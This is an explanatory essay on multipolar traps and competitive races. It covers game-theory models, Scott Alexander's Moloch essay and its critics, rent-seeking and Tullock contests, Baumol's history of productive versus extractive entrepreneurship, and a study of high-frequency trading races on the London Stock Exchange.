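# Multipolar traps and technology races: how competition can reward extraction over shared benefit

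## How sensible choices by each can leave everyone worse off

In a multipolar trap, several competitors each gain by sacrificing a value they share, so they all sacrifice it and none ends up ahead. The competitors may be people, firms, states or AI systems. A technology race, in which reaching a technical goal first is worth much more than reaching it second, can become such a trap when competitors cut safety work to save time. This can happen without anyone being foolish or malicious. Each competitor can reason correctly about their own interests, foresee the bad result, and still help cause it. Most of the explanation comes from economics and game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

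### Costs that fall on other people

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on someone other than the one who acts. Pollution is the standard example. Helbling's *Externalities*, a primer for the International Monetary Fund, lists costs that a polluting factory's owner does not bear: a worse life for people near the smokestack, higher medical bills, and lost income from tourism. Because the owner pays only part of the cost of production, the factory produces too much. With research, the externality is a benefit. Other firms learn from a company's discoveries without paying for them, so companies do less research than would be best for society.

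When people who impose an externality also suffer from it, sensible choices by each can leave them all worse off. Suppose ten factory owners live around one lake. Dumping waste in the lake saves an owner $10 and does $2 of damage to each of the ten, or $20 in all. An owner who dumps gains $8, because the other nine bear $18 of the damage. But when all ten dump, each saves $10 and suffers $20 of damage, so everyone is $10 poorer than if nobody had dumped. No owner can fix this alone, because one who stops dumping gives up $10 in savings and avoids only $2 of damage.

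The economist Arthur Pigou suggested in 1920 that governments tax polluters by the amount of harm they do to others. At the lake, a tax of $18 per owner would make dumping the worse choice. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that the parties can sometimes bargain their way to the better result without a tax. Helbling says this requires clear property rights, bargaining that costs little, and no one who knows more than the others about the deal. He adds that private bargaining cannot work for greenhouse gases because the harm falls on the whole world.

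### Nash equilibrium and the prisoner's dilemma

The state in which all ten owners dump is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no one can do better by changing only their own. Such a state is stable, but it need not be good for anyone. The mathematician John Nash introduced the idea in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (1950). He stated the assumption behind it in *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951), which is that the players neither communicate nor form coalitions.

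The prisoner's dilemma is the most famous example of a bad equilibrium. Each player does best by making the harmful choice, whatever the other does, so both make it, though both would prefer that neither did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the game's discovery is usually credited to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation. In 1950 they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row to see whether the players would reach the equilibrium, and the players did not always make the harmful choice. The name comes from a story the mathematician Albert Tucker made up, in which a prosecutor tempts two prisoners, in separate cells, to testify against each other.

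Two grocers in a small town can illustrate the prisoner's dilemma. Ruth and Karl both close on Sundays and value the day off. If only one opens, that shop takes customers from the other. If both open, they share the same customers as before but work seven days instead of six. Each pair of numbers in the table rates the week for Ruth and then for Karl, counting both takings and rest.

| | Karl closes on Sunday | Karl opens on Sunday |
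|---|---|---|
| Ruth closes on Sunday | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Ruth opens on Sunday | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Karl closes, Ruth gets 4 by opening and 3 by closing. If Karl opens, she gets 2 by opening and 1 by closing. She does better by opening in either case, and so does Karl, so both open and get 2 when they could have had 3. This outcome depends only on the order of the payoffs, from highest to lowest: exploiting a partner who holds back, joint restraint, joint harm, and being the only one to hold back.

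Even if Ruth trusts Karl completely and is sure that he will close, opening still brings her 4 instead of 3. A promise from Karl doesn't change this either. If Ruth felt so bad about cheating a trusting neighbour that she would rather not do it, the 4 would have to be lower, because the numbers are supposed to include everything she cares about. She and Karl would then be playing a different game.

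### The stag hunt

Skyrms (2007), in *Evolution and the Social Contract*, uses these same payoffs and shows that a small change produces that other game. Lowering the 4 to a 2, so that a player no longer gains by exploiting a restrained partner, turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. In a stag hunt, restraint is best if the other player is restrained, and the harmful choice is best if the other is not. The name comes from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a deer only together but can each catch a hare alone.

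| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| You hunt stag | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| You hunt hare | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |

There are now two Nash equilibria. If both hunt stag, neither wants to switch to hare, and if both hunt hare, neither wants to be the only one waiting for a stag. Skyrms also gives David Hume's version, in which two men sit side by side in a boat with one oar each, and one man rowing alone only turns the boat in circles.

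We can see how the games differ by letting *p* stand for the probability that the other player holds back (closes the shop, or hunts stag).

- In the prisoner's dilemma, restraint is worth 1 + 2*p* on average and the harmful choice is worth 2 + 2*p*. The harmful choice is ahead by 1 whatever *p* is.
- In the stag hunt, restraint is worth 1 + 2*p* and hunting hare is worth 2. Restraint is ahead as soon as *p* is above one half.

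Trust makes no difference in a prisoner's dilemma. To get the two players to cooperate, someone has to change the payoffs, through a tax, a law or a contract with penalties. In a stag hunt trust can be enough, so it may only take letting each player see what the other is doing.

How much trust a stag hunt needs depends on the payoffs and the number of hunters. In an earlier lecture, *The Stag Hunt* (2001), Skyrms sets the value of a hare at 3, a shared stag at 4 and a failed stag hunt at 0. With two players, hunting stag then makes sense only if the partner is at least 75% likely to turn up, so a player who thinks the odds are even hunts hare. If the hunt needs all ten members of a group and each decides independently, each of the other nine must be about 97% likely to turn up. With a thousand hunters, the figure is above 99.9%. Hume had already remarked that a thousand neighbours cannot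 agree to drain a meadow, although two can.

A prisoner's dilemma can become a stag hunt when the same players keep meeting. Suppose that after each Sunday there is a 60% chance that Ruth and Karl will face the same choice again, which makes 2.5 Sundays on average. Each can either open every time, or stay closed until the other opens and then open every time after that. Two grocers who follow the conditional plan get 3 a week each, or 7.5 in total. A grocer who always opens against a conditional one gets 4 once and 2 a week afterwards, for a total of 7, while the other gets 4. Two who always open get 5 each. It is now best to be conditional against a conditional partner (7.5 beats 7) and to open against one who always opens (5 beats 4). The game has become a stag hunt because a grocer who cheats today earns less later. If the chance of another round falls below one half, those later losses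 are too small to deter cheating, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. Repetition makes trust worthwhile, but Skyrms points out that even at 60% the players still need to trust each other.

### Incentive effects and selection effects

Competition can change who the players are as well as what they choose. Suppose the town has twenty grocers and a few start opening on Sundays. Most of the others follow within a year, though they would rather be at home. This is an incentive effect, in which existing actors change what they do because competition has changed which choices benefit them. Three owners refuse, perhaps for religious reasons, and lose some customers every week. Five years later, all three have gone out of business, and people who never minded working on Sundays have taken over their shops. This is a selection effect, a change in which actors exist or hold resources because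 some kinds grow faster than others.

Incentive effects and selection look the same to a visitor counting open shops, but they have different consequences. An incentive effect requires owners to notice what pays and act on it, whereas selection works even when owners never change their minds, as with the three stubborn ones. Incentive effects are also easier to undo. If the council brings back Sunday closing in the first year, seventeen grocers will be grateful. After a long period of selection, few grocers who want the rule may be left.

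Skyrms uses the same tables to describe selection. Members of a large population meet at random and play the prisoner's dilemma, each with a fixed habit, and the habit that earns more spreads. When 90% practise restraint, they earn 2.8 on average and the others earn 3.8. When only 10% do, the averages are 1.2 and 2.2. The harmful habit earns 1 more at every stage, so it takes over completely, even though the average for the whole population falls from 3 to 2, because selection depends only on which habit earns more. In the stag hunt, the outcome depends on the starting point. With the payoffs in the table above, restraint spreads if more than half the population already practises it and dies out if fewer do.

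That result depends on players meeting at random. If restrained players mostly meet each other, they can do better than harmful players even in a prisoner's dilemma. With these payoffs, they do better when their chance of meeting a restrained partner is more than 50 percentage points higher than a harmful player's. Skyrms argues that every explanation of how cooperation evolves in a true prisoner's dilemma, from family ties to repeated dealings, relies on this kind of sorting.

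Evidence from Germany suggests that some small shops do disappear in this way, although it concerns long opening hours in general more than Sundays. In 2006 and 2007, 14 of the 16 federal states relaxed their limits, mostly for weekdays and Saturdays. Bavaria kept the old rules more or less by accident, because a vote was tied after the state's prime minister had left the meeting early, which makes it a fair comparison. In *Product Market Deregulation and Employment Outcomes*, Senftleben-König (2014) found that the number of shops with up to five employees fell by 1.6 to 3% in the states that changed their laws, relative to those that did not. Sales and prices showed no robust change. She concludes that trade moved from small shops to large ones. A shop needs at least one person at the till however few customers come in, and this is harder for a business with three employees than for one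 with thirty.

Her data do not record when each shop was open. The owners who closed down may have refused longer hours, or may have tried them and found they could not afford the staff. If the second is right, survival depended on a shop's size and had little to do with how its owner felt about free evenings. Wenzel's model in *Deregulation of shopping hours* is consistent with this second explanation. In the model, a chain gains from freer hours if it is much more efficient than the independent shop, but if the gap is small, the independent may stay open longer and gain instead.

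The loss in Germany was small, and studies of other places found different results. *Evaluating the Impact of Sunday Trading Deregulation* (Genakos and Danchev, 2015) compared 30 European countries from 1999 to 2013 and found that freer Sunday trading raised employment, partly because new firms entered the market. Connolly found that Connecticut's 2012 decision to let grocery stores sell beer on Sundays had no significant long-term effect on liquor stores, whether chain or independent. The outcome in the story of the three stubborn grocers is therefore possible but by no means certain.

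### Competition that serves outsiders

The tables leave out Ruth and Karl's customers. In 2019 North Dakota repealed a law that had kept most shops other than groceries closed on Sunday mornings. In *Opening Hours and Consumer Behavior*, Donna, Hinnosaar and colleagues used location data to show that visits to shops at those hours then rose sharply. Many people evidently wanted to shop then, so the opening hours that the two grocers experience as a trap give their customers a better service.

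Price cuts are the clearest case. Suppose two bakers each sell 100 loaves a day at $3, and a loaf costs $1 to make. Each earns $200. If one cuts the price to $2.50 and wins all the customers, that baker earns $300 and the other earns nothing. If both cut, they earn $150 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and both bakers end up worse off. But the customers save the $100 that the bakers lose, and if cheaper bread also sells more loaves, the town as a whole gains. If the bakers escaped their dilemma by agreeing to keep the price at $3, they would be running a cartel. Similarly, the public has no reason to want Tucker's two prisoners, a pair of robbers, to keep silent.

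A bad result for the competitors can be good for everybody else, so competition itself is not the problem under study. Judging a result means counting the externalities as well as the payoffs in the table. Even when these are counted, Sunday opening is a mixed case. Genakos and Danchev note that closing laws give shoppers less time to compare prices, among other losses, but also give people a common day off to spend with friends and family, a benefit that is hard to measure. They cite research by Gruber and Hungerman, who found that in American states that repealed their Sunday laws, church attendance fell, and drinking and drug use rose among people who had been religious before.

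## What a multipolar trap is

The usual meaning of "multipolar trap" comes from *Meditations on Moloch*, an essay that the psychiatrist Scott Alexander posted on his blog Slate Star Codex on 30 July 2014. "Multipolar" means having several centres of power. Moloch is an ancient god of child sacrifice whom Allen Ginsberg used as an image of modern civilisation in his poem *Howl*. Alexander uses Moloch to explain how conditions that everyone hates can persist without anyone keeping them in place. He argues that people respond to incentives, and their responses add up to something none of them wanted.

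Alexander gives ten examples and four partial ones, from arms races to government handouts for corporations, and then describes what he thinks they have in common. People compete for more of something, which he calls X, and get a chance to gain more of it by giving up something else they value. Those who take the chance prosper, and those who refuse "die out". Once everyone has taken it, their relative positions are about the same as before, but all of them are worse off.

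- There are several actors, and none of them can dictate to the rest.
- They compete over X, which may be profit, votes, territory or rank.
- They share a value that each can trade for more X. Each would gladly keep it if the others kept it too.
- Nobody can bind all of them to keep it.

Alexander's example of a clothing manufacturer meets all four. The owner would like to pay his workers more, and perhaps his rivals would too, but whoever raises wages has to raise prices and loses customers. If the owner didn't care about his workers, wages would be just as low, but there would be no trap because he would be getting what he wants. The blogger Artir makes this point in *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a 2015 reply on his site Nintil.

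Not all of Alexander's own examples fit the definition. One is the dollar auction, in which the highest bidder wins a dollar but the runner-up has to pay too, so both keep bidding long after the price has passed a dollar. Artir asks which other value the bidders are sacrificing, and there doesn't seem to be one, since they only lose money. Zvi, in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, describes the fourteen examples more loosely, as situations where people can get stuck in bad equilibria. That description covers the whole list, but also a great deal that has nothing to do with competition.

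### The fish farms

Alexander's most detailed example is a lake with a thousand identical fish farms, each with a different owner. A farm in clean water earns $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste lowers the earnings of every farm on the lake, including its own, by $1 a month. A filter that removes a farm's waste costs $300 a month to run.

| Farms without a filter | Monthly profit with a filter | Monthly profit without one |
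|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | – |
| 1 | $699 | $999 |
| 300 | $400 | $700 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 |
| 700 | $0 | $300 |
| 1,000 | – | $0 |

An owner called Steve is the first to switch off his filter. He saves $300 and loses $1 to his own pollution, so he gains $299, while his pollution costs the thousand owners $1,000 in total. Each owner gains $299 by switching off, however many others already have, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma with a thousand players. The situation is the same as the lake with ten factories, except that each owner bears a thousandth of the harm he does instead of a tenth.

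The other owners see what Steve is earning and copy him. Once 300 farms have switched off their filters, each polluter makes $700 a month, the same as if everyone had kept filtering. At 400, Steve is down to $600 and asks everyone to sign a pact to filter. All the owners sign except Mike, who then makes $999 a month while the rest make $699. Before long, the signatories start switching off their filters too.

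Up to this point, owners stop using filters because polluting is more profitable, which is an incentive effect. Once more than 700 farms are polluting, there is also a selection effect, because an owner who still runs a filter loses money every month and will eventually have to close.

### Commons, arms races, regulation and conventions

The fish farms closely resemble the pasture in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), by the ecologist Garrett Hardin. Herdsmen share a pasture, and each decides how many animals to graze. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds, while all the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing. So each keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", though Elinor Ostrom later found many communities that look after a commons under their own rules.

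In a tragedy of the commons, people deplete a shared resource, but a multipolar trap doesn't need one. The clothing manufacturers share no resource, and a generous owner suffers because he loses customers to his rivals. In Alexander's lake, the owners harm each other only by polluting the water, so if Steve alone stopped filtering, the others could keep earning $699 indefinitely. But if all the farms sold to the same buyers, and Steve used the $300 he saved to cut his prices, the others would have to switch off their filters or close.

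This affects the remedy. Suppose 600 farms sign a binding pact to filter and 400 stay out. Each signatory earns $300 a month, less than the $600 each outsider earns but more than the zero they would all earn if nobody filtered. Even with only 301 signatories, each would earn $1 a month. So a partial agreement can do some good on a commons. But when the farms also compete for buyers, outsiders can undersell the signatories, and a pact that leaves out even a few farms may ruin its members.

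An arms race can also be a multipolar trap. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) illustrates the nuclear case with a simple example. Building weapons costs 1, and a country that builds them alone takes 2 from its rival, for a net gain of 1. If both build, the result is a standoff and each loses 1. Each country does better by 1 if it builds, whatever its rival does, so both build and give up what they could have bought instead.

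Using the weapons is a different game. If both countries can retaliate, a country that strikes first gets −2, which is worse than the 0 it gets from peace. But a country that expects an attack does better by striking too, because destroying some of the enemy's missiles raises its payoff from −5 to −4. These payoffs make the game a stag hunt, in which reassurance can keep the peace. Some arms races fit neither game. If both governments prefer an armed rivalry to a world where neither has weapons, a situation the essay calls "deadlock", they have no shared value to lose.

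In a regulatory race to the bottom, governments compete for investment by relaxing their labour or environmental rules. This is a multipolar trap if they would all have preferred to keep the rules. Such races seem to be less common than the theory suggests. Artir cites research that found no race in emissions or environmental certification, and one study that found some evidence of a race in employment protection. One reason may be that a government stays in place after losing a factory to its neighbour, while a firm that loses its customers has to close.

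A society can also be stuck in a bad convention, which nobody gains by leaving on their own. Alexander imagines a country with two rules. Everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anybody who breaks a rule, speaks against one or fails to enforce one. All the citizens hate this but obey because they expect the others to. Artir thinks the system would collapse because somebody would tell their family over dinner that the rules are absurd, the family would agree and not kill them, and the news would spread from one circle of friends to the next.

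He may well be right about that country, but talking would not save the fish farms. Nobody gets ahead of their neighbours by taking electric shocks, so once people trust each other to stop, no one has a reason to start again. The fish farmers already know they would all be better off if everyone filtered, but each of them still makes $299 by cheating.

### Hard cases for the definition

Price competition meets all four conditions. The two bakers who undercut each other were competing for customers, both valued the income they gave up, and neither could bind the other. Price competition is a trap for the bakers, even though their customers gain every dollar the bakers lose. Counting only sacrifices that benefit nobody else would exclude such cases, but it would also exclude the badly paid garment workers, since shoppers get cheaper clothes. It seems better to keep the definition and ask separately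 who outside the contest gains or loses.

For the same reason, escaping a trap isn't always good. Artir defends some cartels as cooperation between competitors that might otherwise have destroyed each other. His example is the makers of cathode-ray tubes, the picture tubes in old television sets, who formed a cartel to scale down production in an orderly way as their market shrank. He argues that if a cartel is wasteful, newcomers will see a profit in undercutting it. This is a reasonable argument for many industries, but it is weakest for the one he picked. Few newcomers will build a picture-tube factory for a shrinking market, so the customers who still need tubes have to pay what the cartel asks.

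Doping in sport fits the definition closely. Suppose a drug makes any sprinter 2% faster but damages the heart. If all eight finalists take it, they finish in the same order as before and all damage their hearts, while a sprinter who refuses probably doesn't reach the final. The trap is especially strong because there is only one gold medal, however fast the sprinters run. The example fits less well if the drug helps some people more than others, because a sprinter who moves from fourth place to first is better off and may not want a ban.

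Places at good schools can be limited in number, like medals. Where a good school takes only children who live nearby, parents compete for the houses around it. Alexander describes families in which both parents take jobs to afford one of these houses, giving up time with their children. When all of them do it, prices rise and each family gets the house it would have had anyway. This is a trap as long as the number of good places is fixed. If the extra money leads to more good schools, some of the sacrifice has produced a benefit. Many parents also want the second job for its own sake, so they aren't sacrificing anything.

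Schools and universities also compete with each other. *Notes From Moloch*, a commentary on Alexander's essay, describes a local school system that moved the start of its year from late August to early August to give pupils more time to prepare for end-of-year tests. Once every district does the same, their rankings will be back where they were and pupils will have lost their August holiday. The economist Robert Frank calls this kind of contest a "positional arms race" and sees one among universities, which bid against each other for whatever will raise their rank. A reader quoted him in the comments on Armstrong's *Moloch* (2014), another response to Alexander.

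### What keeps traps from taking everything

Alexander gives four reasons why people still have values left to lose, even if traps are this common. He calls three of them bad (excess resources, physical limits, and the need to please customers or citizens) and one good (coordination).

He illustrates excess resources with rats who arrive on an island full of food. They can safely spend their days making art until the island fills up. After that, rats who give up art and only compete will crowd out the others. Physical limits protect people when destroying them doesn't benefit their exploiters. Even a cruel slave owner has a reason not to work people to death, because he would lose their labour.

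Firms also have to please their customers, and politicians their voters. A coffee grower who uses a poisonous pesticide will lose sales if customers find out. But this pressure protects only what customers or workers care about. If a plantation destroys the habitat of a rare bird, or another tribe's burial ground, and neither group minds, competition will push the grower to go ahead. Coordination has no such limit in principle. Alexander counts governments, guilds, religions, friendships and gentlemen's agreements as forms of coordination, because all of them can change people's incentives.

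He then argues that technology weakens all four. Slave owners could use stimulant drugs and tracking devices to get more work out of slaves without killing them. A grower with a machine that picks coffee no longer has to keep pickers content. Nuclear weapons started a contest that could not have existed before, and the steam engine made it profitable to pollute on a new scale. Alexander accepts that technology can help people coordinate, but he worries that no government could shut down untraceable ways of selling dangerous goods. In the long run, he expects digital minds that can copy themselves to use up any spare resources.

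Technology can remove a restraint, as in these examples, but it can also add one. The fish farmers' filter is an invention, and without it they could keep the lake clean only by ceasing to farm. Artir points out that innovation after the Industrial Revolution freed the advanced economies from the condition of Alexander's rats, and that fertility there has since fallen below two children per woman. Armstrong adds that better information makes it harder to poison coffee drinkers unnoticed. One of his readers objected that the American food industry had lobbied for laws against filming how it treats animals. Armstrong answered that those laws are an example of coordination. The food companies, like the makers of picture tubes, had coordinated at the expense of people outside the group.

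Alexander's pessimism follows only if the losses outweigh the gains over time. He thinks they do mainly because a value, once sacrificed, is gone for good. That is plausible where selection has removed everyone who cared about the value, but it isn't true of the lake, where the owners can switch their filters back on once they have a pact that holds.

### The reply that people are less selfish

Artir mainly objects that Alexander treats people as completely selfish. He suggests the outlook would be much better if we assumed they were only 95% selfish. He thinks most people care a little about others, and that this is enough to escape most traps.

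Some goodwill among the owners would not be enough to keep the filters running. Suppose each owner values someone else's dollar at five cents. Switching off his filter still earns him $299. It costs the other 999 owners a total of $999, but that bothers him only about as much as losing $50 himself, so he switches off. He would hesitate only if he valued other people's dollars at about 30 cents each. Or suppose that 95% of the owners are entirely selfish and the other 5% always filter. The 50 good owners then lose $250 a month each while the 950 polluters each make $50, and soon no good owners are left.

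A little concern for others does much more good when somebody has to organise a pact. If nobody is filtering, a pact that holds would raise the other 999 owners' profits by $700 a month each. An owner who values each dollar of theirs at five cents of his own would value that gain at about $35,000 a month, on top of his own $700, so he would put far more time and money into arranging the pact than a selfish owner would. This may be the best way to read Artir's claim that people with "a pinch of other-regarding preferences" can build institutions that change everyone's incentives.

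The pact he proposes is a conditional contract, similar to a crowdfunding campaign. Every owner promises to run a filter, the promise takes effect only if all thousand owners sign, and a court fines anyone who breaks it. Mike can no longer stay out and collect $999, because without his signature there is no pact and he earns nothing. Each owner chooses between $700 and zero, so even a selfish one should sign.

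But a contract that needs every signature gives every owner a veto. Artir considers an owner who won't sign unless each of the others pays him $100 a month. He would collect $99,900 a month on top of his $700. The others would still get $600 each, which is better than zero, so they might well pay. Every owner would like to be the holdout, and if several try, the contract may never be signed. Artir leaves this problem to the courts, which would have to decide whether anyone had a right to pollute the lake in the first place.

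Artir's contract solves the problem by providing a way to bind everyone, which is missing under the fourth condition. This is a good answer to Alexander's conclusion that only a single power ruling over everything, and on our side, could end traps for good, because a lake doesn't need such a power. It is a weaker answer to the analysis of the trap itself, because Artir assumes that analysis in proposing the contract.

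That analysis doesn't require selfishness either, only competition so intense that firms can't be kind and survive. Alexander's clothing manufacturers may be kind people, but the kindest still go bankrupt first. The critics have a stronger case against this assumption of intense competition. Artir says that real markets are nothing like the perfect competition in textbooks, so firms have some room to treat their workers well. Zvi thinks that people who despair over Moloch imagine perfect competition everywhere, and he notes that kingdoms don't reliably expand until they break and that poisons don't keep turning up in coffee. How much of what people value survives competition therefore depends on how much slack the competitors have, which varies by industry.

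Artir finds states a harder case because they have no court above them to enforce a contract. But he argues that Canada and Mexico live safely beside a neighbour they could never fight off, that some countries have no army at all, and that the world's stock of nuclear weapons has shrunk, though he admits that the Cold War was a massive arms race. He agrees with Alexander that students are stuck competing for credentials, and he thinks nobody yet knows how to solve the problems of copyable digital minds and hostile superintelligence.

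## When taking from others pays better than producing

The two bakers' price war gave their town cheaper bread, while the thousand fish farmers fouled their lake and nobody gained. A baker can win customers only by offering something they prefer. Other contests reward extraction, which means gaining by taking from others or from a common stock instead of producing something new. For example, two firms may hire lobbyists to compete for the only licence to import sugar, but their spending brings in no extra sugar. Economists call this rent-seeking.

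### A contest for a fixed prize

The standard model of rent-seeking comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. Several rivals spend money to win a prize worth *V*, and each rival's chance of winning equals their share of the total spending. Nobody gets their money back. If one rival spends *x* and the others together spend *Y*, that rival can expect to gain

*V* · *x* / (*x* + *Y*) − *x*

Spending one more unit costs 1 and raises the expected winnings by *V* · *Y* / (*x* + *Y*)². It pays to keep spending until the two are equal, which happens when *V* · *Y* = (*x* + *Y*)². If *n* identical rivals all spend the same amount, then *Y* is (*n* − 1)*x* and the total is *nx*. Substituting these gives *V*(*n* − 1)*x* = *n*²*x*², so each rival spends

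*x* = (*n* − 1)*V* / *n*²

Together they spend *n* times as much, or (*n* − 1)*V* / *n*. For a prize of 100, the results are as follows.

| Rivals | Each spends | Total spending | Each expects to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

Two rivals competing for a prize of 100 will each spend 25, so together they spend half of what the prize is worth. Ten rivals would together spend nine-tenths of it. If the two rivals could agree to spend only 1 each, they would still win equally often, and each would expect to gain 49 instead of 25. But a rival who knows the other will spend 1 does best to spend 9, which wins nine times out of ten and gives an expected gain of 81. When both spend 25, neither can do better by changing its own spending. Raising it to 30 would reduce the expected gain from 25 to 24.5, and cutting it to 20 would reduce the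 gain to 24.4.

Spending on competition is wasted only if it produces nothing of value. When architects compete for a commission by drawing better plans, the client gets a better building. A bribe isn't waste in itself either, because the official is richer by the same amount, though people may then spend money competing for the official's job.

Rivals are also seldom identical, as Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues (2013) point out in *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking*. If one rival's dollar counts twice as much as the other's, each spends 22.2. Together they waste 44.4 instead of 50, and the stronger one wins two times out of three.

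### Choosing between producing and taking

The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that models of rent-seeking generally take the prize as given and leave out what the rivals could otherwise have done with their resources. Suppose anyone who enters a contest for 100 has to give up a job that pays 10. Three people will enter, since each can expect to gain 11.1. A fourth would stay out, because with four contestants the expected gain is only 6.25. The three spend 66.7 and give up 30 in wages, so the contest uses up nearly all of the prize's value. If the job paid 12, or if the prize were only 80, the third person would keep working.

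In many conflicts, rivals fight over what they themselves produce. In *The Paradox of Power*, Hirshleifer (1991) studied conflicts in which each side divides its resources between producing and fighting, and the fighting decides how they share their joint output. He concluded that the poorer side often improves its position relative to the richer side, because it has reason to put a larger part of its resources into fighting.

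In a simple version of the model, side A has 200 units of resources and side B has 100. Each unit put into production yields one unit of income, and each side's share of the total income equals its share of the total fighting effort. In equilibrium, each side puts 75 units into fighting. A produces 125 and B produces 25, and each takes half of the total of 150. B started with a third of the resources but ends up with half the income, because A produces most of the income and B gains more by fighting for it than by adding to it.

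Both sides are still worse off than in peace, when A would have had 200 and B 100. Neither can stop fighting on its own, because a side that put nothing into the fight would lose everything it produced.

The richer side comes out relatively ahead only when fighting is decisive enough, meaning that a small lead in effort brings a much larger share. Suppose shares depend on the fifth power of effort. B now puts all 100 units into fighting, A puts in about 119, and A takes about 71% of the income, more than the two-thirds of the resources it started with. But total income has fallen to about 81, so A receives only 57. More decisive fighting can therefore leave the stronger side with less than it had before, even though it gains relative to the weaker side.

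### How rules direct ambition

Baumol (1990), in *Entrepreneurship*, applied similar reasoning to history. He defined entrepreneurs as people who find ingenious ways to add to their own wealth, power and prestige. He thought every society has them, and that "the rules of the game" strongly influence whether they produce things or take them from others.

In ancient Rome, high-status men could make money from land, lending and public office without disgrace. Trade and industry were left mostly to freed slaves, who carried a stigma for life. Cicero governed the province of Cilicia honestly for a term and still came home with 2.2 million sesterces, more than three times what he considered a luxurious yearly income. The Romans had the water mill by the first century BC, but there is little evidence that they used it much before the third century AD.

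Imperial China gave its highest rewards to men who passed examinations in subjects such as Confucian philosophy and calligraphy. Many officials then recovered the cost of their studies from the people they governed. A merchant who grew rich risked having the emperor confiscate his property.

In early medieval Europe, barons got rich by seizing each other's land, and they improved their castles, armour and cavalry to do it. By the end of the eleventh century, towns had won protection from arbitrary taxes and confiscation, and water mills were spreading quickly. Paris had 68 mills along less than a mile of the Seine by the early fourteenth century.

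Baumol also describes a real case that resembles Tullock's contest. The operators of two dams on the same river sued each other repeatedly from the late thirteenth century until the early fifteenth. The downstream operators won because the upstream operators could no longer pay the court fees.

When the rules change, Baumol expects some people to switch from one activity to the other, and others to drop out while people with different talents take their place. The first is an incentive effect and the second a selection effect, and the historical record rarely shows which effect was larger.

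Baumol says that none of his evidence is a formal test. He relied on other historians' work, some of it disputed, and each of his cases has other possible explanations. Some historians think the Romans neglected water mills because they had slaves. Baumol suggests that the Hundred Years' War contributed to Europe's economic decline in the fourteenth century, but the plague returned in the same century and the climate may have turned colder. Even the medieval mills were partly a means of extraction. Their owners may have built them to gain a local monopoly, and Cistercian monks sued to stop their neighbours from using animal-driven mills.

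The economists Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny independently reached the same hypothesis in *The Allocation of Talent* (1991). They argued that able people go where ability earns the most, and that an economy grows more slowly if rent-seeking pays them better than starting or improving businesses. Across countries, they found that growth was faster where a larger share of college students studied engineering and slower where a larger share studied law.

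This is broader evidence than Baumol's, but it doesn't establish that lawyers slow growth. Growing industries may attract students to engineering, and countries with many law students may differ in other ways. Degrees are also a poor measure of extraction. Lawyers protect producers when they enforce contracts, and an engineer may spend a career getting one trader's orders to the stock exchange a few millionths of a second before another's.

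### A race measured in microseconds

Suppose a trader has offered to sell a share for £10.00 when news arrives that makes it worth £10.02. The trader hurries to cancel the offer, and others hurry to buy the share before the price changes. The exchange processes messages one at a time, in order of arrival, so one firm wins even if they all saw the news at the same moment. Finance researchers call this latency arbitrage, where "latency" means the delay before a message arrives.

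Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, measured how much these races are worth. The usual market data leave out failed attempts to trade or cancel, so they record only the winners. Britain's financial regulator used its legal powers to get every message from the London Stock Exchange, including the failed attempts. The data contain about 2.2 billion messages and cover the 350 largest British companies on 43 trading days from August to October 2015.

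A cluster of messages counted as a race if it met four conditions:

- At least two participants acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the market.
- At least one of them was trying to trade, while the others were trying either to trade or to cancel.
- At least one succeeded and at least one failed.
- The messages arrived too close together for the second sender to have been reacting to the first. This window averaged about 200 microseconds (millionths of a second) and was never longer than 500.

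For the hundred largest companies, there were 537 races per stock per day, or about one a minute. Coincidence can't explain them, because if messages arrived at random, two relevant ones would fall within 200 microseconds of each other only once or twice a day. The winner's most common lead over the first loser was 5 to 10 microseconds, though the median was 46 and the average 79. In about 4% of races, the message that reached the exchange second won because of small random delays in the exchange's computers.

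Races took up 0.043 seconds of the trading day for an average share in this group but accounted for about 22% of the value traded. Six firms won 82% of them. The average race was worth about £2, and races across all 350 companies totalled about £132,000 a day.

Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races are worth about £60 million a year in the whole British share market and about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide. The worldwide estimate ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how they define a race. For that estimate, they assume that other exchanges resemble London's in those nine weeks of 2015, and they leave out currencies, bonds and futures.

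These figures measure the prize, not the waste, which is what firms spend on cables, microwave links and skilled staff to be first. The study doesn't total that spending. In a Tullock contest, six equal rivals would together spend five-sixths of the prize's value, but the fastest trading firms aren't equal, and their chances of winning may not be proportional to their spending.

Other investors pay for the prize. For every £10,000 traded, firms that post offers to buy and sell lost about £1.83 in races and earned about 24p outside them. They cover these losses by keeping a wider gap between their buying and selling prices. The cost to any one investor is small, about £42 for every £1 million traded, and Aquilina and colleagues say that ordinary households saving for retirement need not worry about it.

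Defenders of high-frequency trading reply that it makes markets more efficient and more liquid, as Romero (2015) reports in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*. In a liquid market, people can buy or sell at once for close to the current price. The fastest firms supply some of this liquidity, and the top six posted 42% of the offers that traders accepted in races. But two of those firms posted most of these offers, while the other four took about five times as much liquidity as they supplied. Trading costs have fallen a great deal since computers replaced human traders, but most of the fall came before the mid-2000s, when firms still measured the speed race in thousandths of a second or more.

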